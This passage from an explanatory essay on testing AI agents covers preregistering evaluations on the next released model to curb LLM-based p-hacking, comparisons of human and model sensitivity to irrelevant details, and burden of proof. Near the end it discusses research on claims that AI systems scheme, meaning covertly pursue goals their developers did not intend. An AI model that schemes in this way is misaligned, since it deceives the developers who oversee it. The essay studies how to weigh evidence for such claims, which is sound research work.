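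Choosing the code on one set of vials and testing it on fresh ones removes most of this bias. Researchers usually add a further safeguard, preregistration, by publishing their analysis plan before they collect the data. But a language model is always available, so a researcher can privately collect the data first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests that researchers settle the whole procedure on current models, publish it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the final test on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't have tuned the prompt to that model, because it hadn't been released when they published the procedure.

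Thomas and colleagues tried this on two questions with no real effect to find. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, where the true answer should be none. The other was whether food diaries showed people eating less on the second of two consecutive days, which was true for about half of the pairs. They put both questions to 20 models with 11 combinations of prompt and settings, and counted a false finding when a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of pairs. With the next model, 17 of 23 false findings on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the food diaries disappeared. They also preregistered their own study in March 2026. Of the seven combinations that had given a false finding just before that date, six did not give one on Grok 4.20, the next eligible model.

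Many of the diary findings may not have been successful manipulations, because the threshold of 53 out of 100 is easy to cross by luck. Only 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration crossed it, so a configuration tested on a randomly chosen model would fail about 76% of the time. That is close to the 73% of findings that failed on the next model. On the reviews, about 88% of all combinations stayed below the threshold, compared with 74% when the configuration had already produced a false finding on the previous model, so some of those configurations carried over. The study therefore supports using the protocol to filter out lucky results, but it provides less evidence about how well a deliberately tuned prompt transfers between models.

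The commitment itself is still valuable. Four of the six models released after the preregistration still gave a false finding with at least one configuration, so a researcher who waited for a newer model without making the commitment could have searched again. The wait is also short, since the median gap between eligible releases is about ten days. When Thomas and colleagues built real differences into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second test on the same model did.

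Repeating a cue-following test on the next model shows whether the effect generalises. The web-index tag described earlier worked because of how one model had been trained, so a new model might ignore it even if the first result was true. A researcher interested in one particular agent should therefore also preregister a test of that agent on new vials. Either plan should list the codes, the tasks, the number of runs, the scaffold, the smallest effect that matters and how crashed runs will be handled.

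### People react to the surface too

Even if the drop remains after all these checks, researchers disagree about what it means. Some take sensitivity to irrelevant details as a sign that a model matches patterns instead of reasoning. They argue that someone who understands a principle applies it whatever the objects are called. Others reply that people are sensitive to such details too.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with a missing word or phrase and two options for filling the gap. People had an average accuracy of 0.71, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87. Newer models have since replaced both. The best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, did about as well as people.

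Irrelevant details greatly affected people's answers. In one scenario, coffee was on a table and someone turned on the stove. 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% gave that answer when the coffee was replaced with stew. People were also somewhat better at compass directions when the landmark was a city (64%) than when it was a nearby object such as a painting (58%). Models tended to do worse on the same items that people did.

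Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the human errors. In a second group, people who saw a question again often repeated their mistake and wrote a justification for it. But some of these answers may not be reasoning errors. A reader told about a stove may assume that it matters to the story and that the stew is about to go on it. They would assume the same thing the second time, so a retest can't rule this out. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems have some ambiguity.

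Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the open models for parts that responded to irrelevant content, such as "painting" instead of "mountain", and parts that responded to the relation, such as "north of". Switching off the content-sensitive parts reduced the match with human answers much more than switching off the relation-sensitive parts. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning. They don't claim that either lacks abstract knowledge, and they found parts of the models that represented the relations. The most accurate models matched people less closely, and the researchers didn't examine how those models reached their answers.

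The human comparison weakens the argument that a model can't be reasoning if irrelevant details change its answers, because the same argument would imply that the people in this study weren't reasoning either. It doesn't show that the model reasons in some purer sense. A person or a model can also have an ability and fail to use it on a given occasion. Someone who gets the stew wrong can usually see the mistake when it is pointed out, and an agent misled by a sample code may still be able to do the chemistry.

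None of this makes the ion agent more dependable. A laboratory that uses it would lose the same samples whether or not a tired chemist would have made the same mistake. The comparison would matter more if trained chemists did the same work with the same vials, codes and budget. If the code also lowered their scores by 15 points, removing misleading labels from the laboratory would be a better remedy than replacing the agent.

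### Who has to prove what

When the evidence fits both explanations, the conclusion depends on which one researchers assume by default. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, discuss this problem in claims that AI systems scheme, meaning they covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They compare this research with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and observers took it as a new phrase without having counted how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense.

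Herbert Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to talk. He recorded Nim's sessions, counted the signs and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right ones, much as von Osten had done with Hans. Nim's longest "sentence" was a 16-sign request for an orange. The data fitted a simpler explanation, that Nim produced signs for things he liked until somebody gave him one.

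Summerfield and colleagues cite the principle of parsimony, that researchers shouldn't attribute behaviour to a complex mental process if a simpler one would explain it. By this principle, anyone claiming that a scientific agent reasoned would first have to rule out recall, leaked answers and cues.

But the principle doesn't always favour "pattern matching". Summerfield and colleagues also object to studies that treat any departure from perfect behaviour as evidence of scheming, since random variation and odd inputs cause departures too. The same objection applies to taking every drop in score as proof that an agent can't reason. It also isn't always obvious which explanation is simpler. Remembering the textbook can't explain how GPT-5 found three quarters of the altered laws in NewtonBench, and a long list of separate tricks would be a more complicated explanation than some general method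 for fitting laws to data.

Some safety researchers argue for a lower standard of proof when the possible harm is severe. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the stakes shouldn't change how anyone assesses the evidence. The stakes can still affect how people act on that evidence. For example, a laboratory could reasonably let an agent with a 17-point cue effect suggest experiments but not handle the lab's only sample of a rare compound.

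In the ion example, the agent solved 54 of the misleading tasks, so it wasn't simply reporting whatever the code suggested. The code still influenced it, since it lost 17 points. The burden of proof therefore matters only for what the experiment didn't vary, such as whether the agent solved those 54 tasks with its own heating tests or with some other cue that nobody thought to remove.
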